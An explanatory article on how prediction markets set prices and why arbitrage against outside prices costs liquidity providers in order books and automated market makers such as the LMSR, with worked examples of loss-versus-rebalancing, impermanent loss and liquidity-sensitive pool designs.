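# Arbitrage and liquidity provider losses when prediction market prices differ from outside prices

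## How prediction market prices are set and who supplies the liquidity

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on whether something will happen, such as a candidate winning, a central bank cutting rates, or Bitcoin ending the next five minutes higher than it started. Contracts on the same event often trade in several places at once, sometimes at different prices. When one market lags behind another, traders who watch both can buy the underpriced side, and the loss tends to fall on whoever put up the money they trade against.

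The basic contract is a share that pays either $1 or nothing. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. A question with many possible answers, such as an election with six candidates, has a separate yes-or-no contract for each answer.

Exactly one of the two shares pays, so a YES and a NO together are worth $1, and their prices have to add up to about $1. If YES cost 55 cents and NO cost 40, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and collect $1 when the market resolved, and that buying would push the prices up until the gap was gone. Most platforms build this rule into how trading works. On Polymarket, a large platform that settles its trades on a blockchain, a new market gets its first price when, for example, one person offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, according to Polymarket. The exchange turns the combined $1 into one share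 of each kind and gives each buyer the share they bid on. Fees can shift the total slightly. ForecastEx, another platform, includes a one-cent fee in its prices, so a pair there costs $1.01, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*.

Traders and researchers also read the YES price as a probability. If an event has a 60% chance, a YES share pays 60 cents on average. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to make 10 cents a share by buying at 50 cents and nothing by buying at 60. Such buyers push the price up towards 60, and people who think the event less likely push it down. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, write this as p ≈ E[X], where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and E[X] is its average value. They say that essentially all empirical work on prediction markets relies on this reading. Moallemi,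 Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, get an exact match rather than an approximate one only by assuming that prices carry no allowance for risk and that interest rates are zero. Real traders may want a discount for locking up their money until a distant event.

### Order books and pools

An order book is a list of offers to buy and sell. If one person offers to buy YES at 34 cents and another offers to sell at 40, both offers wait until someone accepts them or their owners cancel. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, every trade pairs a maker, whose offer was waiting, with a taker, who accepts it. The spread is the difference between the best buying price and the best selling price, here 6 cents. The single price shown on the screen may be one at which nobody can trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint, here 37 cents, unless the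 spread is wider than 10 cents, when it shows the price of the last trade. A gap between the displayed prices on two platforms can therefore disappear once a trader pays the spread on both.

When several offers compete, Polymarket US, a separate exchange, fills the one with the best price first. If prices are equal, it fills the oldest offer first.

Order books work well when plenty of people post offers. On an obscure question there may be no offers at all, or one to buy at 20 cents and one to sell at 80. A pool lets people trade without waiting for someone else's offer. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the prediction market version in papers of 2003 and 2007. In his design, usually called an automated market maker, a fund trades with anyone at any time, at a price that a formula computes from the trades so far. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* describes ready-made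 software for two market makers with different formulas, both of which need funding before they can start.

The constant product formula is easier to follow by hand. Suppose a pool holds 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares. The price of YES is the NO holding divided by the total, 100/200, or 50 cents. A trader pays in $10 to buy YES. Without needing anyone's approval, the pool's software turns the $10 into 10 YES and 10 NO, then gives the trader enough YES to bring the product of the two holdings back to 10,000. With 110 NO in the pool, it has to keep 10,000/110 = 90.9 YES. The trader gets the other 19.1 shares at an average of about 52 cents each, and the price of YES rises to 110/200.9, just under 55 cents.

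Hanson's own formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), has an adjustable setting, b. A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the most the pool can lose, which is b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, however much people trade. With b at $100 and a yes-or-no question, the pool can lose at most about $69.

Most prediction markets with a lot of trading now use order books. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a pool is worth its cost while there are few people to trade with, but once enough traders arrive, they can quote their own prices and nobody needs to pay for a pool. Polymarket began with a pool and switched to an order book. Blockchain exchanges for ordinary crypto tokens moved from order books to pools, so the history does not show that one system is better in general.

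The table's entries for Kalshi, Polymarket, Polymarket US, Gemini (a crypto company that also runs a prediction market) and Manifold (a site that uses play money) come from the platforms' own documentation. The others come from Gebele and Matthes's January 2026 survey, and some of those smaller platforms may have changed since.

| Platform | System | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Order book | November 2026 |
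| Polymarket | Order book | November 2026 |
| Polymarket US | Order book | Undated documentation |
| Gemini Predictions | Order book | November 2026 |
| Manifold | Both: trades go to waiting offers first, then to a pool | Undated documentation |
| PredictIt | Order book | January 2026 |
| Futuur | Hybrid of pool and order book | January 2026 |
| Limitless | Mixed | January 2026 |
| Myriad | Constant product pool | January 2026 |
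| Omen/Presagio | Constant product pool | January 2026 |
| Seer, Truemarkets | Pools | January 2026 |

### Who puts up the money

Some pools run on deposits from the public. *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books* (Amini, Bichuch and Feinstein, 2025) describes how they work. Depositors put cash into the pool, and bettors trade against it. The pool pays the winning bets, and the depositors share the trading fees and whatever remains. Depositors are passive in that the formula sets the price of every trade. According to the paper, their position is risky and they need fees to make up for it. The paper also treats adding money after betting has started as a kind of bet.

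Other pools have a sponsor who expects to lose. Moallemi and colleagues describe the operator of such a pool as someone who buys information by absorbing losses to better-informed traders in return for a price that reflects what they know. Manifold works this way on a small scale. Whoever creates a question there pays a fee in the site's currency, mana, all of which goes into the pool. Anyone can add more, but Manifold warns that sponsors should "always expect to lose mana" by doing so. Sponsors get less back the further the probability moves after they pay in. According to an older Manifold help page, *Why does creating a market cost M$?*, the more correct the market is when the question resolves, the smaller the refund.

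In an order book anyone can be a maker, and plenty of ordinary users are, but the steady supply tends to come from firms. Kalshi advertises that its customers trade with each other and that there is no house, but Davis-Diver (2026) reported in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* that most of its makers are professional trading institutions. One of them, Kalshi Trading, is an affiliate of the exchange. Kalshi announced its first dedicated institutional maker, part of the trading firm Susquehanna, in April 2024. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket* that another firm, Jump Trading, would receive small ownership stakes in both companies in exchange for providing liquidity. The Polymarket stake was to grow with the amount of trading capacity Jump supplied to Polymarket's US operation. Baird-Remba (2026) found in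 *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that most of these firms' competitors were still holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal worries.

### How makers earn their money

In the textbook account, a market maker earns the spread. A firm that buys YES at 34 cents and sells it at 40 keeps 6 cents, if both trades happen before the odds change. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the spread as payment for risk, and it widens or narrows as conditions change. In practice, the spread may be a small part of a maker's profit. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers 738,393 trades over about 24 hours in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets. The persistent makers in that sample made 91.4% of their profit at settlement, when the shares they still held paid out, and under 9% from buying and selling before then. The sample covers only one day and one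 unusually fast type of contract, so the split could be quite different in an election market that runs for months.

Fees are another source of income for makers. Polymarket charges only takers, using the formula C × rate × p × (1 − p), where C is the number of shares, p is the price and the rate runs from 0 to 0.05 depending on the subject. At the top rate, the fee on 100 shares is $1.25 at a price of 50 cents and 45 cents at a price of 90 cents. Polymarket passes part of the fees to the makers on the other side of those trades. The standard share depends on a maker's recent volume and starts at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days, which rules out most casual users.

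Platforms also pay makers for having offers in the book, whether or not anyone accepts them. Polymarket samples each book once a minute and favours offers close to the midpoint. If the cutoff is 3 cents from the midpoint, an offer 1 cent away scores four times as much per share as an offer 2 cents away. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* makes similar daily payments. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which is due to end on January 1, 2027, pays between $1 and $1,000 a day in each market with a reward, based on a snapshot of the book every second. If the offers on either side of the book fall short of a target size, no one earns a reward for that second, so a lone maker in a thin market could quote all day and earn very little.

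Under its *Liquidity Provider Program*, Kalshi names a group of markets, and firms bid the smallest payment they would accept to meet its quoting requirements there. A list from mid-2026 has nine such groups, including hourly New York weather and music streaming counts, and each group has only one or two providers. Kalshi says members of a separate, selective program for market makers get financial benefits, lower fees, different position limits and better access in return for obligations such as keeping the market orderly.

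### Volume and depth

Volume is how much people have traded over a period. Depth is how much someone would have to trade right now to move the price by a given amount. In the constant product pool above, $10 moved the price by almost 5 cents. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the same $10 would have moved the price by half a cent.

Manifold's *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?* explains that a busy market is not necessarily a deep one. If people have already traded 100,000 in mana on a question, the next trader cannot trade against the shares they hold, only against the pool and the offers open at that moment. (Manifold once added mana to a pool for each new trader, up to the hundredth, but that was the site's choice and not a result of the trading.) Depth can also disappear just when people want it. *Who Aggregates Information?* cites a finding by Dai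 and colleagues (2026) that makers in Polymarket's five-minute markets cut their depth sharply when the close is near and the result is still in doubt. In *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, Baird-Remba (2026) reported that patchy trading on the larger finance questions leads to outsize price moves.

A pool can also be deep but have hardly any volume. A sponsor can fund a large pool on a question that nobody trades on for a week. The price then stays where the last trader left it, regardless of what has happened since.

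### Outside price and fair price

The outside price is the price of the same event on another market. For a five-minute Bitcoin contract, it can be the price of Bitcoin itself on a large exchange, which a trader then has to convert into a probability. The fair price is the probability of the event given all public information, and traders cannot observe it directly. Moallemi and colleagues model it as changing only when new information arrives, so the best guess of tomorrow's fair price is today's. In their model, it ends at 0 or 1 when the question resolves.

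Many models treat the price on another venue as the contract's true value. That is reasonable when the other venue is deep and busy, but doubtful when it is as thin as the market under study. The two venues' contracts may also differ in substance. Gebele and Matthes give the example of markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi's version uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. The two readings often differ, so a price gap between those markets may be correct.

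Suppose that two venues list identical contracts, with YES at 50 cents on the first and 60 cents on the second. A trader can buy YES for 50 cents on the first and NO for 40 cents on the second. The pair costs 90 cents and pays $1 whatever happens, which leaves 10 cents before fees and spreads, and the trader doesn't need to know which price was right. A trader who trusts the 60-cent price might buy only YES, for an average gain of 10 cents a share and a loss of 50 cents a share if the event does not happen. Both traders buy YES on the first venue. If that venue uses an order book, the maker offering to sell at 50 cents can cancel until the order arrives. If it uses a pool, the pool keeps selling at prices set by its formula, at 50 cents, then 52, then 55, until the price is close to 60, and the depositors or the sponsor bear the cost.

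## Why a price gap costs the liquidity provider money

How much a pool gives up in that last case depends on its pricing formula. With the LMSR, a calculator is enough to work it out. Write Y and N for the numbers of YES and NO shares the pool has sold so far. The LMSR keeps a running total

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and a trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The price of YES at any moment is the cost of the next tiny fraction of a share, which comes to e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)). Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, recommend this version of the rule as the most straightforward one to put into practice.

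Suppose b is 100 and the pool has sold nothing yet, so YES costs 50 cents. On another venue, YES costs 60 cents and NO costs 40. A trader buys YES from the pool until its price reaches 60 cents, which takes 100 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.55 shares and costs $22.31, an average of 55 cents each. The trader then buys 40.55 NO shares on the other venue for $16.22. The pairs cost $38.53 and pay $40.55 whatever happens, so the trader has locked in $2.01 (the cents are rounded). Buying more would lose money, because the next YES share would cost more than 60 cents and its matching NO share 40, while the pair would pay only $1.

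The $2.01 comes out of the pool. Whoever sold the NO shares got 40 cents each, which is what the shares were worth on average, but the pool sold YES shares worth 60 cents for an average of 55 cents. If the event happens, the pool pays out $40.55 against the $22.31 it took in and loses $18.23. If it doesn't happen, the pool keeps the $22.31. The event has a 60% chance of happening, so the pool's average loss is $2.01.

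Both results follow one pattern. The loss is b times the logarithm of the new price of the winning outcome divided by its old price: 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) is $18.23, and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) is minus $22.31. If the pool's old price is q and the outside price is p, the average is therefore

b × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) derives the same identity for a question with any number of outcomes. People who study these markets have long known the identity, and *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) traces the trader's side of it to Hanson's 2007 paper.

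If the outside price had been 55 cents instead of 60, the loss would have been 50 cents. Halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter because the trader buys about half as many shares and makes about half as much on each. For a small gap d, the loss is close to b × d² / (2p(1 − p)).

A constant product pool gives almost the same answer. In the pool from the last section, with 100 shares of each kind, moving the price from 50 to 60 cents costs the trader $22.47 and yields 40.82 YES shares. The matching NO shares cost $16.33, so the profit is $2.02. This is close to the LMSR figure because at 50 cents a constant product pool with 100 of each share has the same depth as an LMSR pool with b at 100. More generally, Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2024), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, proved that any pool that holds a function of its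 reserves constant and meets a few basic conditions can be rewritten as a prediction market with a running total like C, and vice versa. Since a YES and a NO together are worth a dollar, a pool that swaps shares for shares and one that sells them for cash can offer identical trades.

### When the gap costs the pool nothing

In the example, the gap opened because the outside price moved and the pool's price didn't. A trade in the pool can also open a gap. Suppose both prices start at 50 cents, no news arrives, and a fan acting on a hunch spends $22.31 on YES in the pool. The pool's price rises to 60 cents, and the outside price stays at 50.

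The fan now holds 40.55 shares worth $20.27, having overpaid by $2.04. An arbitrageur buys 40.55 NO shares from the pool for $18.23, which returns its price to 50 cents, and buys 40.55 YES shares outside for $20.27. The pairs cost $38.50 and pay $40.55, so the arbitrageur makes the $2.04 that the fan overpaid. The pool has collected $22.31 from the fan and $18.23 from the arbitrageur, which together cover the $40.55 it will owe whichever side wins. It breaks even before fees, and any fees it charged would apply to both trades.

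*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of correction rebalancing arbitrage and the second reversion arbitrage. Its theory measures what the first kind costs a pool, but not the profits from the second, which depend on how much uninformed trading there is.

The two prices at a single moment don't show whether the gap between them will cost the pool money. A pool 10 cents away from the outside price may be about to lose $2 or to break even, depending on which price moved. Adding up every gap to estimate liquidity providers' losses would therefore overstate them, because the total would include gaps created by fans' mistaken trades.

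### Why thin markets drift

Correcting a gap earns roughly b × d² / (2p(1 − p)), but the trader has to pay a blockchain fee or spend a few minutes on the trade. If that fee or time is worth $1, a gap is worth correcting only when d is larger than the square root of 2p(1 − p)/b. At a price of 50 cents, this threshold is about 7 cents when b = 100 and 0.7 cents when b = 10,000. Traders leave smaller gaps uncorrected. Near the extremes, the threshold is smaller in cents but larger relative to the price. With b = 100 and a pool price of 5 cents, it is about 3 cents, so the pool price could stay at 5 cents while the outside price is 8 cents.

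*Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing* (Willetts and Harrington, 2024) simulates crypto pools in which arbitrageurs trade only when they would earn more than a set number of dollars. Having to lock up money also deters traders. In the first example, the trader locks up $38.53 until the event resolves to earn $2.01.

A small bet can also open a gap in a small pool. With b at 100, as in the last section's pool, a $10 bet on YES moves the price by almost 5 cents. Undoing the move would earn 46 cents, so nobody does it. A second $10 bet moves the price to 59.1 cents, and correcting it would then earn $1.67, which may be enough for somebody to do it. While the gap is too small to be worth correcting, the price depends on the most recent bets. Moving the price to the edge of this range takes a bet of about $15 in this pool and about $140 in the pool with b at 10,000.

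The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that a trader's expected profit from learning a fact is b times the amount of information the fact carries about the outcome. Suppose a trader could read a long court filing that will leave them thinking the chance is either 60% or 40%, each equally likely. Reading it is worth $2.01 in the pool with b = 100 and $201 in the pool with b = 10,000, which might be enough to pay for the trader's time.

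Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, pointed out that an open offer exposes the trader who posted it to a loss whenever public news arrives before anyone accepts it, so traders have little reason to post offers where trading is rare. Chen and Pennock add that posting an offer in a thin market reveals what the trader knows, with little chance of any benefit. These problems leave order books on obscure questions empty.

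### What the pool is worth at each price

A pool goes through many price gaps, and the pool value function, V(p), avoids having to work out each one separately. It gives what the pool's holdings are worth once arbitrage has moved the pool's price to p, counting each YES share at p and each NO share at 1 − p.

V(p) is the smallest value of p × (YES held) + (1 − p) × (NO held) across all the holdings the pool's formula allows. Arbitrageurs trade until they can take no more value out, which leaves the pool with this minimum. In Moallemi and colleagues' version, an LMSR pool has V(p) = b × H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the price, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. A constant product pool has V(p) = 2L√(p(1 − p)), where L is the number of shares of each kind it holds at 50 cents.

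| Price of YES | LMSR pool, b = 100 | Constant product pool, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $69.31 | $100.00 |
| 60 cents | $67.30 | $97.98 |
| 80 cents | $50.04 | $80.00 |
| 95 cents | $19.85 | $43.59 |
| 99 cents | $5.60 | $19.90 |
| $1 | $0 | $0 |

At 50 cents, the LMSR pool is equivalent to 69.31 YES shares and 69.31 NO shares, together worth $69.31 at any price. If nobody traded when the outside price went to 60 cents, the pool would still be worth $69.31. After the arbitrageur has finished, the pool is equivalent to 51.08 YES shares and 91.63 NO shares, worth $67.30 at the new price. The difference is the $2.01 from the first example, which is also in the table.

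The graph of V(p) is a hill-shaped curve that touches zero at both ends. If nobody trades, the value of the pool's holdings follows a straight line tangent to the curve at the pool's old price. The loss from a correction is the vertical distance between the line and the curve at the new price. According to *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014), a trader's gain from correcting the price is also a gap between a tangent and a curve in any pool that charges through a running total. The line and the curve separate faster when the curve bends more sharply, so a given price gap costs the pool more.

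### Loss-versus-rebalancing

The LVR measure comes from research on ordinary crypto pools, such as ones that exchange ether for dollars. Milionis and colleagues compare the pool with an imaginary trader who starts with the same holdings and copies the size and timing of each of its trades, but trades at the outside price. LVR is the imaginary trader's wealth minus the pool's.

Suppose the outside price moves up by a small amount, dP. Arbitrageurs buy from the pool until it catches up. The pool's price climbs from the old level to the new one along the way, so the pool sells at an average that is only half of dP above the old price. The imaginary trader sells the same shares at the full new price. The difference is half of dP on each share. The number of shares is dP times the bend of the hill, written −V″(p), so the loss is ½ × (−V″(p)) × dP². Averaged over time, dP² becomes the variance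 rate of the price, which gives

LVR rate = −½ × V″(p) × (variance rate of the price)

For the LMSR, −V″(p) is b/(p(1 − p)), and the formula adds up the earlier small-gap rule over an endless series of tiny gaps. At 50 cents with b = 100, −V″ is 400, so the pool trades about 4 shares for every cent the price moves. If the price typically moves 3 cents a day, the pool loses about ½ × 400 × 0.03² = 18 cents a day. If it typically moves 6 cents a day, the pool loses 72 cents. At 90 cents, the pool trades about 11 shares per cent, and it loses about 50 cents a day if the price typically moves 3 cents. But contracts near 90 cents often move less than contracts near 50 cents, so the loss in practice depends on how the price behaves as well as on the curve. Designers have proposed curves fitted to particular kinds of price movement.

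The liquidity provider loses money only by trading at a worse price than the outside market's. Selling as the price rises and buying as it falls does not cause the loss, since an imaginary trader who makes the same trades at the outside price breaks even on average.

### The total loss by the time the question resolves

An ether pool can run forever, and it keeps losing money as long as the price moves. Milionis and colleagues' formula for a constant product pool implies that if ether typically moves 5% a day, the pool loses about 0.03% of its value every day. But a prediction market's price has to finish at $0 or $1, so the total loss can be calculated before trading starts.

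Moallemi and colleagues show that the average loss up to any time is V(p0), where p0 is the opening price, minus the average of V at that time. V is zero at resolution, so the average loss over the whole life of the market is V(p0). This result does not depend on the path the price took, how fast it moved or how often anyone corrected the pool's price.

Less frequent corrections make the pool's loss more variable but leave the average unchanged, even though one big gap costs four times as much as one half its size. Suppose the outside price starts at 50 cents and moves up or down by 5 cents on Monday, and again on Tuesday, with even chances each time. If an arbitrageur corrects the LMSR pool on both days, the pool loses about 50 cents each day, or about $1.01 in total, whichever way the price goes. If the arbitrageur comes only on Tuesday night, half the time the price is at 60 or 40 and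 the pool loses $2.01, and half the time the price is back at 50 and the pool loses nothing. The average loss is again about $1.01.

Under the LMSR, the pool's loss is b times the natural logarithm of the winning outcome's final price divided by its opening price. If b is 100, the question opened at 50 cents, and trading went on until everyone knew the answer, the final price is $1 and the pool has lost 100 × ln 2 = $69.31. The loss is the same however much trading happens in between and however many fans trade on hunches. Whatever the fans overpay goes to the traders who correct the price.

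With n outcomes that all open at the same price, the same reasoning gives b × ln n, Hanson's limit from the last section. A six-candidate election with b at 100 can cost the sponsor up to $179.18. The sponsor can lose more than this limit when opening prices are unequal. With the same b, a yes-or-no question that opens at 5 cents and resolves YES costs the sponsor 100 × ln(1/0.05), or about $300. That should happen only one time in twenty, and the average loss is $19.85.

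For the same reason, the opening price matters to the sponsor who funds the pool. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) advises sponsors to open at their own best guess. If the rest of the world thinks an event is 90% likely and the sponsor opens the pool at 50 cents, the first arbitrageur to notice makes an average of $36.81 by trading on public information. That is more than the $32.51 that a pool opening at 90 cents loses on average over its whole life.

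### Does thin trading make the loss worse?

If the total loss is the same however much people trade, low volume should hurt a liquidity provider mainly by reducing fee income. At a fee of 1% of the money traders pay, a pool with b = 100 that opened at 50 cents needs about $6,900 of trading to cover its $69.31 loss. If it gets $500 of trading, it collects $5 in fees, and the sponsor or the depositors pay the other $64. A deeper pool with b = 10,000 loses $6,931 and needs about $690,000 of trading to cover it, so making a quiet market deeper in the hope of attracting traders risks a much larger loss.

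Data on parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen, suggest how large these losses can get. In one week of September 2026, Moshrefi and colleagues counted 11.4 million parlay trades on Kalshi across 5.76 million different parlays, or about two trades each. Kalshi doesn't run pools for parlays; professional firms quote prices on request. The researchers replayed the recorded trades from 83 basketball games through simulated LMSR pools, with a separate pool for each combination. The pools lost $174,050, or about $2,100 a game. When the researchers linked the pools, so that a trade in one also updated the prices in related ones, the total became a gain of $31. Much of the original loss therefore came from paying repeatedly for the same information. The exact figures are uncertain because replayed trades can't respond to the new prices, but each separate pool adds its own potential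 loss, and the fees from two trades won't cover it.

The conclusion holds up well for pools that stay open until the answer is known. It needs three qualifications.

The pool loses less if trading stops before the answer is known. Suppose an election market closes the night before the vote, with the price equally likely to be at 90 or at 10 cents. The LMSR pool with b = 100 has then lost $36.81 on average instead of $69.31. If nobody trades, it loses nothing, so a thin market that closes early can cost less than a busy one. If trading stays open after the event, a lack of interest saves the pool very little. A trader who moves the price from 99 cents to $1 then earns about $1, so with the $1 cost from before, the price will probably reach at least 99 cents, and the pool will have paid nearly all of its $69.31.

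Fees also affect which gaps arbitrageurs correct, so fee income and losses are not fully separate. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), arbitrage keeps a pool's price within a band around the outside price, and the fee sets the band's width.

The third qualification is that the subsidy may not buy what the sponsor wants, which is an accurate price while the question is still open. In a busy market, the $69 goes to people who moved the price early, as they learned things. In a neglected market, it may all go to a single trader who buys YES from 50 cents up to 99 after the result is on the news. The sponsor then loses almost the same amount for information that was already public. The forum post's author suggests lowering b once the key information is public, which would avoid part of this loss.

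### Loss-versus-rebalancing and impermanent loss

Crypto investors more often talk about impermanent loss, which compares depositing tokens in the pool with keeping them. It is called impermanent because it disappears if the price returns to where it started.

Suppose the outside price rises from 50 to 60 cents and then returns to 50, and an arbitrageur corrects the LMSR pool with b = 100 after each move. The impermanent loss is $2.01 at 60 cents and zero once the price returns to 50, because the pool then holds exactly what it started with. LVR is $4.05 after both moves, $2.01 from the rise and $2.04 from the fall. The imaginary trader made $4.05 by selling 40.55 YES shares at 60 cents and buying them back at 50, while the pool sold the same number of shares for $22.31 and bought them back for the same amount.

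Milionis and colleagues argue that LVR is the true loss, mostly because impermanent loss does not add up consistently over time. In the example, it is positive for each half of the round trip but zero for the whole. It can also rise or fall over the same week depending on the past date chosen as the baseline, and it is the same for a calm month and a volatile one if the starting and final prices match.

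Comparing a pool with its starting holdings also mixes its trading losses with gains or losses on the assets it held. Researchers compared the returns of a large ether–dollar pool, including fees, with two benchmarks over a year ending in July 2022. Against the ether it held at the start, the pool appeared to earn 17.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 27%. Against a benchmark updated every minute, it earned 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4%. Almost all the variation in the first figure came from changes in the price of ether.

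The two measures have the same average, provided that prices have no predictable drift. LVR varies less, so it is better for judging a pool's performance over a short period. In a prediction market, the difference between them also shrinks towards the end. A pool that opened at 50 cents and stayed open until the answer was known has an impermanent loss of $69.31, and the price won't come back from $1, so the loss is permanent. Someone who plans to leave their money in the pool until resolution can use either measure. For someone who expects to withdraw next week, impermanent loss gives the amount they will actually be short, and LVR gives the part of it they should expect on average.

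### What the calculations assume

The most important assumption is that the outside price is right. In Milionis and colleagues' model, the outside exchange is also infinitely deep and charges nothing, and arbitrageurs watch the pool continuously. They defend these assumptions for ether, where they put the share of trading on large centralised exchanges at around 90%. In a prediction market, the outside venue may be another thin market. If its price wandered from 50 to 60 cents and back for no good reason, the pool would end up no poorer. The $4.05 of LVR in the round trip above would be profit it could have made by trading against other people's mistakes on the outside venue. Whether to call that a loss depends on whether the liquidity provider could have made those trades.

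Willetts and Harrington, who work for a company that builds pools, take this objection further. They say nobody can trade perfectly and without costs, as the LVR benchmark assumes. In their simulations, where the benchmark includes fees and a spread, pools often did better than trading on an exchange.

Trading costs on the outside venue save the pool very little, however. If the fair price in the first example is still 60 cents but the outside venue sells NO at 42 cents instead of 40, the arbitrageur stops when the pool reaches 58 cents and makes $1.29 instead of $2.01. The pool still loses $1.93, because it sold 32.28 shares below the fair price. The 64-cent difference goes to whoever sold the NO shares for 2 cents more than they were each worth. Milionis and colleagues mention a similar effect on blockchains, where arbitrageurs bid against each other to trade first and part of the profit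 goes to the people who process the transactions.

The formula for the LVR rate also assumes that the price moves smoothly. Prediction market prices often jump, for example when a court rules or a candidate withdraws. The rate is then a poor guide to the loss on any particular day, but the relative entropy formula still gives the loss from each jump, and the total is still V(p0), as in the Monday and Tuesday example, where the price moves in 5-cent steps.

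The total also depends on the outside price having no predictable drift, so that a contract at 60 cents pays off 60% of the time, and on the liquidity provider leaving the money in place. A provider who withdraws half when the price reaches 80 cents stops losing on that half, while one who adds money at 50 cents the day before a big announcement takes on most of the expected loss and earns only one day's fees.

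## Pool designs that limit the loss or spread it evenly

Every pool described so far loses money on average to the people who correct its price, unless fees make up the difference. Hanson planned for this loss in the 2007 paper, where a patron pays a "modest subsidy" to keep the pool open and gets a forecast in return. If the loss buys a forecast, a designer has to cap it and then control when, and at which prices, the pool pays it out.

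The LMSR already caps the pool's loss, and extra traders don't raise the cap. Suppose b is 100 and traders move the price of YES from 50 to 80 cents, in one step or several. The pool loses $47.00 if the event happens and gains $91.63 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right forecast, the pool loses $19.27 on average, which is what the patron pays to learn that the chance is 80% rather than 50%.

A patron can therefore choose b from a budget. To lose at most $500 on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50 cents, the patron sets b at 500/ln 2, or about 721. For six candidates with equal opening prices, the same budget limits b to about 279.

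Hanson also showed that one pool covering every combination of several questions can lose no more than separate pools for each question can lose in total, as long as b stays the same. Three pools on whether it will rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with b at 100 and opening prices of 50 cents, can lose up to $207.94 in total. A single pool over the eight possible combinations can lose up to 100 × ln 8, which is also $207.94, and it lets people bet on rain on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Its prices are difficult to compute because each added question doubles the number of combinations.

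The choice of b also matters to a provider who wants a profit rather than a forecast. In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?*, the pool's loss to informed traders grows in proportion to its depth, while its earnings from other trades grow more and more slowly. There is therefore a middle depth at which the provider earns the most, and adding money to the pool beyond that point reduces profit.

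### A pool that gets deeper as people trade

Sponsors have to choose the LMSR's liquidity parameter b before they know how many traders will come. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, called the choice "more art than science". The LMSR never adjusts b afterwards, so a dollar moves the price as easily after a million dollars of trading as it did at the start.

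Their fix is to let b grow with the number of shares sold:

b = α × (Y + N)

where α is a small constant. The rest of the LMSR formula stays the same. The pool has to start as if it had already sold a few shares, or b would be zero. Suppose α is 0.05 and the pool starts with 100 imaginary shares of each kind, which nobody owns. Then b is 10, and a $10 bet on YES moves its price from 53 to 82 cents. After traders have bought 1,000 shares of each kind, b is 110, and a $10 bet moves the price by 4 cents.

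The pool's maximum loss stays at its starting value of 10 × ln 2, or $6.93. (Othman and colleagues put the limit at $106.93 for this case because they count the 100 starting shares as a debt.) An ordinary LMSR pool with b fixed at 110 could lose $76.25. The sponsor gets a deep pool with the maximum loss of a shallow one, but early traders have to trade while the pool is still shallow.

Traders pay for the extra depth. In this pool, YES and NO each cost about 53.5 cents when the pool has sold equal numbers of both, so a pair costs $1.07 and pays $1. The 1,000 shares of each kind bring in $1,069.31 and cost the pool $1,000, a profit of $69.31. In general, the prices of all n outcomes add up to between 1 and 1 + α × n × ln n. Othman and colleagues compare the excess over 1 to a bookmaker's commission and suggest setting α to match the 5% to 20% that such businesses usually take.

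They also proved that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, because no pricing rule can keep the prices adding up to exactly $1, charge the same for a trade however the trader splits it up, and still deepen with trading. If a YES and a NO always cost $1 together, selling 10,000 more of each adds exactly $10,000 to the running total C, whatever C was before. Prices are the slope of C, so these sales change neither the prices nor how far the next bet moves them. Li and Vaughan (2013), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, give the example of an election market that has sold 100 Democratic shares and no Republican ones. In an ordinary pool, the next bet would cost the same and move prices as much as it would after sales of 10,100 and 10,000.

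A simpler plan would charge a fee and spend part of it on raising b. Othman and colleagues considered this and rejected it, partly because raising b moves every price towards the middle. If YES is at 80 cents and b goes from 100 to 200, the price drops to 67 cents without anybody trading. One large order would also cost more or less than the same order split into pieces, depending on when the pool updates b.

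When prices add up to more than $1, traders cannot sell shares back to the pool. If they could, and YES and NO each cost 53.5 cents, anyone could sell one of each without owning them, collect $1.07, and owe only $1. Someone who wants to get out of YES has to buy NO instead. There is also a range of beliefs at which nobody trades. At these prices, a trader who puts the chance of YES between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to buy either share, so an arbitrageur who sees an outside price of 48 cents would not trade with the pool.

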